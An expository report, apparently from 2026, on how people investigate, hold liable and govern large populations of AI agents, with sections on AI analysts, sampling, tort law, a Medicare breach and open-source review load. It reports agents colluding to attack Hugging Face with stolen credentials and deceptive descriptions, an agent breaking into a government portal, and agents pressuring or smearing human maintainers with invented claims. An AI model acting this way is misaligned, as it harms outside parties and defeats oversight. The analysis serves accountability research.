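A language model can read the text much faster. By the third visit, OpenAI was letting the investigators process 400 million tokens a minute. At that rate, a single pass over 2.6 billion tokens takes six and a half minutes.

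### AI systems as analysts

The investigators had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. These analysts searched all the transcripts twelve times, each time for a different kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents. They picked out relevant passages, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other analysts followed up the highest-rated passages and a random selection of the rest, then wrote reports.

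This moved the bottleneck to reading what the analysts produced, which came to well over a thousand pages. At 500 words a page, reading it all once would take more than 33 hours, without checking anything. The investigators did not have time to use much of what three of the twelve searches found in the full set. Two of those three covered large joint projects and team structures, where a view of the whole group matters most, though the investigators also studied these in other ways.

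The analysts made mistakes that took a while to notice. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception also missed the falsified records. The investigators think a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

A subtler problem was that the analysts often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The analyst that summarised the episode did not make clear that the description was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first might have been too harsh, because other agents on the board had approved the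 change.

A second opinion from the same model is a weak check because it is likely to repeat the first one's errors. Using a different model or having a person read the original passage would help more, but the investigators could check only a limited number of passages by hand.

GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident, so the investigators were asking a model to report on misconduct by copies of itself and of a related model. The investigators did not notice it lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had. They also worried that reading so many examples of agents colluding might make an analyst more likely to collude.

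They used it anyway because there was no other way to examine so much material in the time they had. The account it gave was broad but unreliable, while a careful reading would have covered only a tiny fraction of the material. Quoted messages are the easier findings to trust because a person can check them against the board. The claim that almost no agent considered alerting a human is harder to trust because it depends on the analysts not having missed any who did.

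Hugging Face made the same choice. It was using a language model to sort security warnings when it detected the attack, and it then had AI analysts examine more than 17,000 recorded events. The company says this took hours instead of days. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes the company's explanation that thousands of failed attempts hid the successful one, and that reconstructing 17,600 actions by hand was impractical. Reading those actions at 30 seconds each would take about 147 hours, or a few days for a team. Decoding them would take longer, and Hugging Face was trying to remove an intruder that was still active.

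Safety filters also hindered both inquiries. The commercial models that Hugging Face tried first refused to process the attack records because their filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own computers. The independent investigators had similar trouble until OpenAI turned off the filters for them. An investigator without such an arrangement would need a suitable model ready beforehand.

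### The limits of sampling

When there is too much material to read in full, people usually read a random sample, which works well for common behaviour. Wijk and colleagues needed only 30 randomly chosen agents to see how far one coordinator's assignments had spread.

Rare events need far larger samples. If an event occurs in a share p of interactions, the chance that a random sample of n interactions includes at least one is

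1 − (1 − p)^n

To have a 95% chance of seeing an event that occurs once in 10,000 interactions, a reviewer needs to read about 30,000 of them, which takes 250 hours at 30 seconds each. A reviewer who recognises the event only half the time needs to read about 60,000. Even if a reviewer finds nothing in 30,000 interactions, the event could still be occurring about once in 10,000, or 100 times a day in a population with a million interactions a day.

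The formula assumes the event is equally likely in every interaction, but agents that read one another's messages tend to change their behaviour together. On 11 July, most of the agents on the board joined the attack within hours. Even a large sample from 10 July would have given a poor estimate of their behaviour a day later.

Sampling has a further weakness when the harm lies in a combination of messages. Suppose a reviewer reads a random 10% of messages, and a plan makes sense only to someone who has seen two particular messages. The reviewer has a 1% chance (0.1 × 0.1) of seeing both. If the plan is spread over three messages, the chance of seeing them all falls to 0.1%. The same reasoning helps explain why the third visit changed the investigation so much. A random 30% of the activity would include both sides of an exchange about 9% of the time, compared with 81% for a random 90%.

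Some group patterns contain no suspicious message. In the pricing experiments, an honest shop might have charged any one of the prices, and researchers saw the problem only when they compared the sellers' prices over many rounds. On the OpenAI board, about 87% of entries were fragments of files, so a random sample of 100 entries would have been mostly meaningless strings of characters, even if the complete files contained instructions for an attack.

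### Measuring the whole population

The alternative is to measure something across every agent and read only where the measurement looks unusual. Researchers did this on Moltbook, tracking activity and replies across millions of public posts, too many for anyone to read. This takes less work than reading every post, but someone has to choose what to measure.

In a review of its own training records, OpenAI used automated monitors to look for unauthorised communication between agents during one of the training runs that contributed to the main model in the incident. The overall rate stayed roughly constant, but the rate of more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to, rose sharply. Anyone tracking only the overall rate would have missed this rise.

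Wijk and colleagues tried to measure the messages' influence as well as their volume. Their analysts rated from 1 to 5 how much each important message changed what its reader did next. The team then squared the ratings, so that a 5 counted 25 times as much as a 1. By this measure, a small share of the messages accounted for much of the influence. A monitor that could identify such messages early would give people far less to read. However, these ratings came from the same fallible analysts and relied on knowing what each reader did afterwards.

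A measurement also needs a comparison, since copies of one model can behave alike without any contact. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* offers a statistical test for this, but it would be harder to apply to 1,200 agents that join and leave at different times than to small groups playing a guessing game.

Such methods also depend on having records from all the agents, and the type of record can change the conclusion. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction, in which the company concluded from 17,600 recorded actions that the intruder wanted to steal the test's solutions. The independent investigators could also read the agents' reasoning, and found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. A single company held almost all the transcripts and could hand them over. If the 1,200 agents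 had belonged to 1,200 owners, an investigator would have had to ask each owner for transcripts.

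## Legal responsibility when many agents act for many owners

A court dealing with 1,200 owners would need the same scattered transcripts as an investigator, and would then have to decide how much each owner should pay. A hypothetical case shows how well existing law can handle this.

An agent comparing products for its owner confuses a small bicycle helmet maker with a company of a similar name, and tells other agents that the maker's helmets failed a safety test. By evening, 1,000 agents belonging to 400 owners have passed the claim on. Of these agents, 500 run on a model from company A, 300 on one from company B and 200 on one from company C. Shopping agents stop recommending the helmets, shops cancel orders, and the helmet maker closes with losses of $600,000. Any one of the messages on its own would have cost it a few sales at most.

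To recover the money, the helmet maker has to establish who acted, who could have foreseen the harm, who caused it and who can be found. The details vary between countries, and the older doctrines below come from common-law countries such as the United States, Canada and England.

### Agency law and the owners

Under agency law, someone who appoints another person to act for them is liable for what that person does within the authority given. Employers are likewise liable for their employees' carelessness at work. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them, so AI agents are not agents in this legal sense.

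If an agent is a tool, its actions count as its owner's. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's chatbot gave him a wrong answer about a fare. The tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was responsible for its own answer, and rejected that argument.

That dispute involved one company and one wrong answer. Here there are 400 owners, and most of them asked their agents to find a good helmet or follow the cycling news, never to warn anybody. Treating the agents as tools stops these owners from blaming the software, but it also means the helmet maker can't use the rule that makes employers pay for an employee's carelessness even if they did nothing wrong themselves. A tool cannot be careless, so the helmet maker generally has to show that the owner was, for example by ignoring earlier warnings about the agent.

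The legal scholar Noam Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, finds agency law useful for describing the problem, since an AI agent may know things its owner does not and has discretion over how to act. He doubts that the incentives, supervision and penalties used to control human agents will work as well on AI agents, which decide quickly and for reasons that are hard to inspect. Responsibility is even harder to assign when agents delegate, as they did on the OpenAI message board, where they passed parts of their assignments to others. A court would struggle to decide whom the last agent in such a chain was acting for.

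### Negligence and the missing cause

A negligence claim requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, and damage that the breach caused. Common-law courts rarely recognise a duty to protect strangers from purely financial loss, so the helmet maker would probably sue for defamation as well. Defamation law fits better in one respect, because a person who repeats a damaging falsehood can be liable just like the person who started it. But in the United States a claimant usually still has to prove at least carelessness, and most of these owners never saw the message.

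An owner can foresee that an agent might repeat something false, but few owners could foresee a thousand agents doing so in one day. The three developers are better placed to anticipate this, because they see how very large numbers of people use their models and can find out that copies of a model make the same mistakes.

Courts may still be reluctant to blame developers. In 2025 a court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The judge found no negligence, and noted that OpenAI had worked to reduce errors and warned users about them. The journalist had also checked the claim and never published it. A shopping agent that silently drops a product from its list may not check anything first, so a claimant harmed by the omission could have a stronger case.

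Causation is the hardest part. Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. Suppose the helmet maker fails once 600 agents have passed on the claim:

| Agents removed | Agents left | Does the helmet maker survive? |
|---|---|---|
| One owner's three agents | 997 | No |
| All agents on company C's model | 800 | No |
| All agents on company B's model | 700 | No |
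| All agents on company A's model | 500 | Yes |

By this test, no owner caused the collapse by passing on the claim, and neither did companies B and C. Only company A did, because its model was the most popular. Even that is doubtful, since the owners who used its model might otherwise have used another. In a real case, nobody would know the threshold either.

The owner of the agent that made the original mistake looks like a better defendant, because without that mistake the other agents would have had nothing to repeat. But that owner may have no money. There may also be no original mistake. If fifty copies of one model separately confused the two companies, removing any one of them would change nothing.

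Courts have met a similar problem with pollution, where many factories each release too little to do harm alone. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* allows a court to treat each contributor as a cause if the contributions were enough together. Even then, $600,000 divided equally comes to $600 per agent, or $1,500 for the average owner, which is less than it would cost the helmet maker to sue most of them. Some courts can make one defendant pay everything and leave that defendant to seek the others' shares, but many US states have restricted this rule, and it would be harsh on someone with two agents.

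Suing the developers by market share would be cheaper. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court allowed this for a woman harmed by a drug her mother had taken, because she could not tell which manufacturer had made it. Under the same rule, company A would owe $300,000, company B $180,000 and company C $120,000. But the drug companies had all sold the same harmful product, and a model that usually gets its facts right is not obviously defective. Courts have rarely extended the rule to other products.

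### Product liability and the new EU directive

Product liability removes the need to prove carelessness. Under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, an injured person must prove a defect, damage and a link between them, as Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers software, including cloud services, and treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers, according to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

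Courts judging whether a product is defective must consider its ability to keep learning after sale and the risks of connecting it to other products. In cases about groups of agents, claimants could therefore argue that an agent that is safe by itself is still defective if it treats whatever other agents send it as true.

The helmet maker can't use any of this, because only natural persons may claim. Trading in the owner's name wouldn't help either. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that a business selling an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for lost money. It contrasts this with JPMorgan, which makes customers bear any losses their AI agents make.

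The directive does cover medically recognised psychological harm. If the collapse made the founder ill, she could try to claim for the illness, though she would still have to trace it to a defect in a particular agent.

If the agents instead called a dangerous helmet safe and a cyclist was injured, the claimant would be a natural person with a physical injury. The cyclist would still have to show that a product was at fault, because the directive excludes information such as media content and e-books. US law has a similar difficulty. In 2025 a federal court in Florida let a product liability claim proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over the design of its app but not over the ideas the chatbot expressed. An agent's tendency to repeat unverified claims might count as design, but the claim about the helmet looks more like an idea.

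The rules on evidence may help such claimants more than the definition of a product does. A court can order a defendant to disclose evidence, and presume the product defective if the defendant refuses. Germany's implementing law, published on 27 October 2026, also lets courts order third parties, such as suppliers and software providers, to disclose evidence, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). This could include transcripts held by companies the cyclist has not sued. But third parties may withhold business secrets, and the product is not presumed defective if they refuse to disclose evidence.

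Free software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, which could leave no manufacturer to sue for some of the programs people use to run their agents. Implementation is also uneven. Spain was still at an early stage in late October 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The old directive still applies to earlier products, so both directives will apply for about ten years. In the United Kingdom, the Law Commission has proposed treating software and AI as products, but its final report is not due until late 2027.

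### The withdrawn directive and the AI Act

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which could have helped the helmet maker because it dealt with claims based on fault. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* describes its purpose as setting common rules on disclosing information and the burden of proof. In some cases, a court would have presumed that a defendant's carelessness led to the AI system's output. The claimant would still have had to show that the output caused the damage. The directive could therefore have made it easier for the helmet maker to link an owner's carelessness to one message, but the helmet maker would still have had to prove that the message caused its collapse.

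The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Incidents involving AI agents have since revived the debate. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that by 26 October 2026 the Parliament's centrist parties were divided over bringing back liability rules.

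Italy has acted alone. A decree in force since 30 September 2026 gives people harmed by an AI system access to evidence, a presumption of causation that the defendant can rebut, and the right to sue the defendant's insurer directly, according to Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*. It is unclear how an Italian court would apply the presumption to 400 owners at once. If the court presumed that each owner had caused the whole loss, each could try to rebut the presumption by blaming the other 399.

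The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, aims to prevent harm and does not set up a scheme for compensating victims. It sorts AI systems by risk, with the strictest duties for uses such as recruitment, policing and critical infrastructure. An agent that compares helmets would probably fall into one of the lower classes, and so would a thousand of them, because the Act classifies each system by its purpose and has no class for a population of agents.

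The Act imposes extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, including a duty to assess risks that could spread widely. But these duties apply to one developer's model at a time. Companies A, B and C could each test their own model thoroughly without learning how agents built on the three models would react to one another. The EU has also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

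### Platforms that carry the messages

If the agents spread the claim on a site like Moltbook, the helmet maker might sue the site. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of what others post. That would probably protect the site, because the agents wrote the posts. The developers have a weaker claim to this protection because their own models generated the words, but courts have not settled whether it covers them.

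In the EU, a platform that hosts other people's content generally isn't liable for it unless the platform knows that something is illegal and fails to remove it promptly. This rule works reasonably well when a rumour takes weeks to spread. But the helmet maker would have had to discover the posts, report them and get an answer within hours.

Agents may also interact without a platform, by exchanging messages over email or through services built for something else, as OpenAI's agents did with a service for installing software. Where a platform exists, its account records may be the most useful thing it can provide, because they could identify owners. But the records help only if the platform has checked who is behind each account, and Moltbook had about 88 registered agents for every human owner.

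### California's ban on blaming the AI

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This applies to developers and owners alike.

AB 316 leaves defendants their other defences, including evidence about causation, about whether they could have foreseen the harm, and about other people's fault. Each of the 400 owners could obey the law and still argue, correctly, that the helmet maker would have failed without that owner's agent. So although the law settles who acted, it doesn't make it easier to prove who caused the loss.

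### Is existing law enough?

Those who think so start from the fact that every agent has an owner or developer who chose to run it. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that courts can judge the people who build and use a machine by objective standards, such as whether they took reasonable care, without asking what the machine intended. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), takes a similar view. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*, he said that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does, nobody asks what to do about the tool.

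This position has advantages. Judges can adapt general standards to new facts, while a law written for the agents of 2026 may soon be out of date. Such a law could also burden people whose agents do nothing dangerous. But Ferguson assumes that the tool did as it was told. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. And even if every agent has an owner, some harms might have happened no matter what any one owner did.

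Supporters of new rules disagree about which part of the problem to fix. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from AI* (2024), Gabriel Weil argues for strict liability (liability without fault), compulsory insurance, and extra damages in cases that could easily have been much worse. Under strict liability, the helmet maker would still have to prove causation, but not carelessness. Strict liability is better applied to developers than to owners, because a developer can change how all copies of its model treat unverified claims.

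Compulsory insurance would make sure somebody could pay. But insurers rely on most customers not claiming at the same time, and copies of one model tend to fail together. A single error in one company's model could lead to claims against hundreds of policies on the same day, and that risk would make cover expensive or hard to find.

Registering agents would help to identify their owners. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) examines what institutions markets would need if agents did much of the buying and selling, including ways to hold someone accountable for them. The law could go further and give agents their own legal identity, as it does for companies, which can therefore make contracts and be sued. One danger is that an owner could leave an agent with no assets and let liability fall on it.

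The existing rules look adequate when one owner's agent harms one victim. Neither strict liability nor registration would be enough for the helmet maker, which would also need a rule for dividing a loss that nobody caused alone. One option is to divide it by market share. This is crude, because a careful developer would pay at the same rate as a careless one, but it would give the helmet maker three defendants it could find.

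### The Medicare breach

Legal responsibility also depends on someone learning about the harm. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and opened non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the response from emails and text messages that the government later released.

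| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal at about 4 or 5 a.m. | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach after reviewing old runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness and take the portal offline | 88 |
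| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

The agent broke in when it was still 18 June in the United States, 84 days before 10 September. OpenAI took 54 days to record what had happened and another 29 to tell anyone in Australia. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts".

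All of this involved a single agent, and one company owned it, had built its model and held its records. The harm was also small, as OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Even so, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

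Much of the delay was avoidable. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that after OpenAI began monitoring its training runs in real time, it told New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours. But the helmet maker was ruined in a day, and none of the 400 owners knew enough to report everything that had happened.

### What the authorities have done

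On 10 November 2026 the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered into the breach. It plans to create an AI safety regulator that could fine companies and would enforce standards, including a requirement to report incidents quickly, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). The government has not published the full review and expects to introduce legislation in 2027.

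It is still unclear whether the breach itself was illegal. The federal police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Criminal law is hard to apply here partly because many offences depend on what a person knew or intended, and no person at OpenAI appears to have told the agent to break in.

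The review suggested a new offence that would avoid this difficulty. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a company would commit a crime if a model it had developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. This would suit the Medicare case well but the helmet maker's case less well, because companies A, B and C could each argue that passing on one mistaken product warning is not harmful conduct.

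In the United States, the FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating the AI industry. It is looking for unfair or deceptive practices, the usual basis of its consumer protection work. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for information, each more than 50 pages long, and on 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). The investigation also includes METR, whose researchers helped to reconstruct the message board. By 4 November the FTC had not announced any formal action against either company.

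The FTC can demand records from several developers at once, which a small firm could hardly afford to do through the courts. But the agency chooses its own cases, and a business cannot sue under the FTC Act. An FTC case against company A might change how the company's agents handle unverified claims but leave the helmet maker uncompensated.

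## Organisations that review work by hand: the case of open-source software

Courts deal with harm after it happens, while open-source projects try to catch mistakes earlier by having people check each contribution before it becomes part of the software. The code is public, and anyone may propose a change, usually through a pull request on GitHub, where many projects keep their code. A maintainer reads the proposal, may ask for corrections, and then merges it into the software or closes it.

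Maintainers are often volunteers, and a few of them may maintain software that people use worldwide. One example is curl, which transfers data over the internet. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, writes in *The pressure* (2026) that it has perhaps thirty billion installations. In 2025, curl's security team had seven members.

Open-source projects could accept proposals from anyone because writing one took effort. Contributors had to learn how the code worked, which often took longer than the maintainer needed to check the result. That kept the number of proposals down and showed that the contributor was serious. An agent can write a plausible proposal in minutes, and the agent's owner may never read it.

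### How a queue behaves near its limit

Suppose a reviewer can handle 10 items a day and items arrive at random times. The average time in days between an item's arrival and the reviewer's decision is

1/(capacity − arrivals)

where both numbers are per day. Multiplying this by the daily arrivals gives the average number of unfinished items.

| Arrivals per day | Average time to a decision | Average number of unfinished items |
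|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 days | 1 |
| 8 | 0.5 days | 4 |
| 9 | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 days | 19 |
| 20 | No stable average | Grows by 10 a day |

An increase in arrivals of only 19%, from 8 to 9.5, quadruples the average time. Random arrivals sometimes come in clusters, and a reviewer with little spare time takes much longer to catch up after each cluster.

The formula applies to a single reviewer who takes items in order of arrival, once arrivals have stayed below capacity long enough for the queue to settle. It also assumes that items arrive independently and that review times follow an exponential distribution, in which most are short and a few are very long. In real queues, items may arrive in batches, which makes waits longer, and reviewers may hurry or skip items when the queue grows.

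A backlog can also last much longer than the surge that caused it. If a reviewer can handle 10 items a day and 20 arrive every day for 30 days, 300 are left over. When arrivals fall back to 8 a day, the backlog shrinks by only 2 a day and takes 150 days to clear.

A flood like this does not have to be emergent behaviour, since agents that never interact can cause one.

### From false reports to accurate ones

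From April 2019, curl ran a bug bounty, which paid outsiders for reporting security flaws. It uncovered 87 confirmed flaws and paid more than $100,000 in rewards. In earlier years, over 15% of reports were of real flaws, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%. *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) attributes the drop partly to AI-written reports of flaws that did not exist.

Stenberg estimated in mid-2025 that each report took up three or four people for half an hour to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. When 15% of reports are real, the team has to read about seven to find one vulnerability, which takes 10 to 80 hours of work. At 5% it has to read twenty, which takes 30 to 240 hours. The team was receiving only about two reports a week at the time, but some members had perhaps three hours a week for curl.

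According to LWN, a news site about Linux and open-source software, Stenberg first asked reporters to disclose any use of AI, but after the first few reports they no longer did so. He banned some reporters, but they could open new accounts, and public shaming helped only a little. The bounty ended on 31 January 2026.

On 1 March, curl resumed accepting reports through its old platform, HackerOne, without rewards. The false reports had largely disappeared. In April, *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) put the share of reports that identified real vulnerabilities back at 15 to 16%, but reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Ending the rewards may have improved the quality, but it is unlikely to fully explain the change, because maintainers of more than twenty other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they were seeing the same trend.

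The accurate reports were harder to deal with. In May the team received more than one a day. In October about ten a day arrived over a weekend and the days that followed, according to Stenberg's weekly update of 24 October 2026. In his slides for a talk that month, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), he estimates that each issue takes hours to days and that better reports take longer. If a report takes four hours, ten a day would occupy five people full time.

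Stenberg (2026) argues in *ignore the slop* that the team can quickly dismiss an obviously false report, but ignoring an accurate one would leave users exposed. Better models therefore don't solve the review problem and may make it worse for a while, even though each confirmed report makes the software safer.

Many people also run similar models on the same code and report the same flaw. The team learns little more from ten reports of a flaw than from one, but someone still has to read all ten closely enough to see that they match.

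Most of the flaws are minor. As of May 2026, curl's most recent high-severity vulnerability dated from October 2023. On 5 November, an Anthropic scanning service that the project had signed up for sent it an automated email listing 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The service itself rated 44 low severity and one medium (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*).

### When refusing a contribution has a cost

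In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a charting library downloaded about 130 million times a month. Willison (2026) noted that the task was labelled "Good first issue", which projects use for easy tasks for newcomers. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the proposal because matplotlib requires a human who can show they understand any new code.

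The agent then looked up Shambaugh's past work and personal information, and published a blog post that accused him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting his "little fiefdom". The agent invented some of the post's details. It later apologised, but continued to propose changes to other projects.

In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh thought it more than likely that no human had told the agent to write the post. He wrote this before the agent's owner came forward and without having seen the agent's SOUL.md file. Readers cannot tell from a post alone who was behind it, and the same was true of the viral posts on Moltbook.

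Whoever was responsible, the post made refusal more work. Closing an unwanted pull request normally takes about a minute, but Shambaugh had to answer a public attack on his character. He did not give in, though a maintainer who expects such attacks might accept a weak contribution or stop volunteering. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, in July 2026 an agent that the institute was testing with some safety filters off invented online identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

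Matplotlib's rule is also meant to help train future maintainers. Reviewing a beginner's work often takes longer than doing it oneself, but a beginner who stays may later become a maintainer and review other people's contributions. An agent that takes the beginner's task uses up review time without training anyone.

### A company that doubled its output

Companies also review code by hand, and one coped with a large increase in volume. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Their data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

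The 564 developers with at least three active months averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Other changes at the company may account for some of this, and the researchers' main estimate of the effect of AI use is a 1.46-fold increase. Splitting work into smaller pieces does not explain the increase, because the typical pull request also got longer.

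The company's total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, while the number of people reviewing them grew by a factor of only 1.5. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were later about 310. The table applies the study's percentages to both numbers.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
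| Reviewed by an AI system | 19 | 260 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, but the number that no person reviewed rose ninefold. Many of the extra human reviews were approvals without a comment.

The usual signs of falling quality did not appear. The share of pull requests that the company merged slipped from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues consider essentially flat, and the share that undid earlier changes fell slightly. However, a steady merge rate is weak evidence of quality once reviewers have become less strict, and counting reversals misses defects that nobody has noticed yet. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly.

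This result counts partly against the idea that human institutions cannot keep up. Contributions grew about twice as fast as the number of reviewers, yet the company was not overwhelmed by a growing backlog. It kept pace largely by having AI systems do more of the checking, so the result is weaker evidence if those systems miss problems that human reviewers would have caught. Conditions at the company were also unusually favourable, with no limit on spending on AI tools and many new code repositories. In its older repositories, the gain in output was small and not statistically significant.

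A company has options that an open-source project lacks. It knows who wrote each change, so it can ask the author to fix it later or tell them to slow down. It can also move staff from writing code to reviewing it. An open-source project receives changes from strangers who may never return, and it cannot order anyone to review those changes.

Some open projects have nevertheless reduced human review too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. A person other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with detectable AI use. This difference disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, so a few very active contributors probably accounted for most of it.

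*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests that people wrote with AI help closed without an explicit review. Contributors who had written little of the existing code got their AI-assisted pull requests approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. One would expect the opposite, since newcomers are more likely to miss mistakes in AI-written code.

When people do review AI-generated code, the review can take longer than it does for human code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code needed 11.8% more rounds of review than human code. He et al. found no extra rounds at their company, but AI-authored pull requests there took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge.

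### What the responses cost

The simplest response is to stop accepting submissions. The curl project took no vulnerability reports from 1 July until 3 August 2026, as announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026). Stenberg calls this possibly the project's best decision in a long while in *What the bliss taught us* (2026). The maintainers rested and returned to features they had neglected. No emergency occurred, though he could not yet rule out that attackers had used the month to exploit unreported flaws.

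A pause helps reviewers, but it reduces their work only if some of the reports it delays are never sent. By October, curl's team was again struggling to keep up. Courts and public consultations generally have to consider every valid submission, so they could not close for a month in the same way.

A less drastic option is to limit how many pull requests each contributor can have open at a time. In October, curl reduced this number to two, whether or not the contributor uses AI. The limit also slows down good contributors, and someone with several accounts can get around it.

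HackerOne lowers a user's reputation score after a bad report, but someone with a new account has little to lose. A project could accept work only from people with a good record, but honest newcomers would then have no way to build one. Identity schemes could make accounts harder to replace. Stenberg has also considered charging a fee for each report, but he expects international payments and disputes to create more work. The fee would also put off some people who had found real flaws.

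A project can handle more reports by letting more people help review them. Since 26 October, curl has asked people to publicly report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities, which make up over 90% of submissions. Anyone can now help check a report or improve the fix. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, accepts that each report still takes as much work as before, and that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users get the fix.

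Money could also pay for more reviewers, but few of the companies that use curl contribute. Paying customers still received support during the July pause, which gave other companies a reason to sign up, but none did.

Automatic checks take much less effort than human review when a computer can test the work. A pull request to curl has to pass about 200 automated jobs before a maintainer spends time on it. Vulnerability reports are harder to screen automatically because someone has to judge whether a flaw could hurt anybody in practice. Stenberg thinks AI systems are great at finding bugs but still weak at understanding how much those bugs matter for security.

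The project also uses AI systems to review code. They can read every change, but a reviewer and an author that run on the same model may miss the same mistake. AI systems that investigate agents have the same problem. Human review also teaches maintainers how the code works. If they approve more and more changes that none of them has read, fewer people will understand the software well enough to review later changes.

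## Proposals for governing populations of agents

Limits on each contributor, such as curl's, fail when one person can open many accounts. Several proposals for governing agents start with this problem and would tie every agent to an owner. Others would change the rules of the markets where agents trade, halt agents automatically, have AI systems watch them, or give outsiders a right to investigate. By November 2026 each proposal existed only in part:

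| Proposal | In use | Tested | On paper only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers and records | Agents' own descriptions of themselves; payment schemes that flag purchases by agents | Tracing an agent through a model provider's logs | A widely trusted issuer of agent IDs |
| Bounded economies | Sandboxes inside one company | Simulated marketplaces | Separate currencies and taxes for agents |
| Circuit breakers | Rate limits on single platforms | Alarms for single agents | Halts that work across platforms |
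| Automated overseers | Monitors that developers run on their own agents | AI analysts in an investigation | Independent AI judges |
| Independent investigators | None with a right of access | One inquiry within limits the company set | A standing body with guaranteed access |

### Identifiers and records

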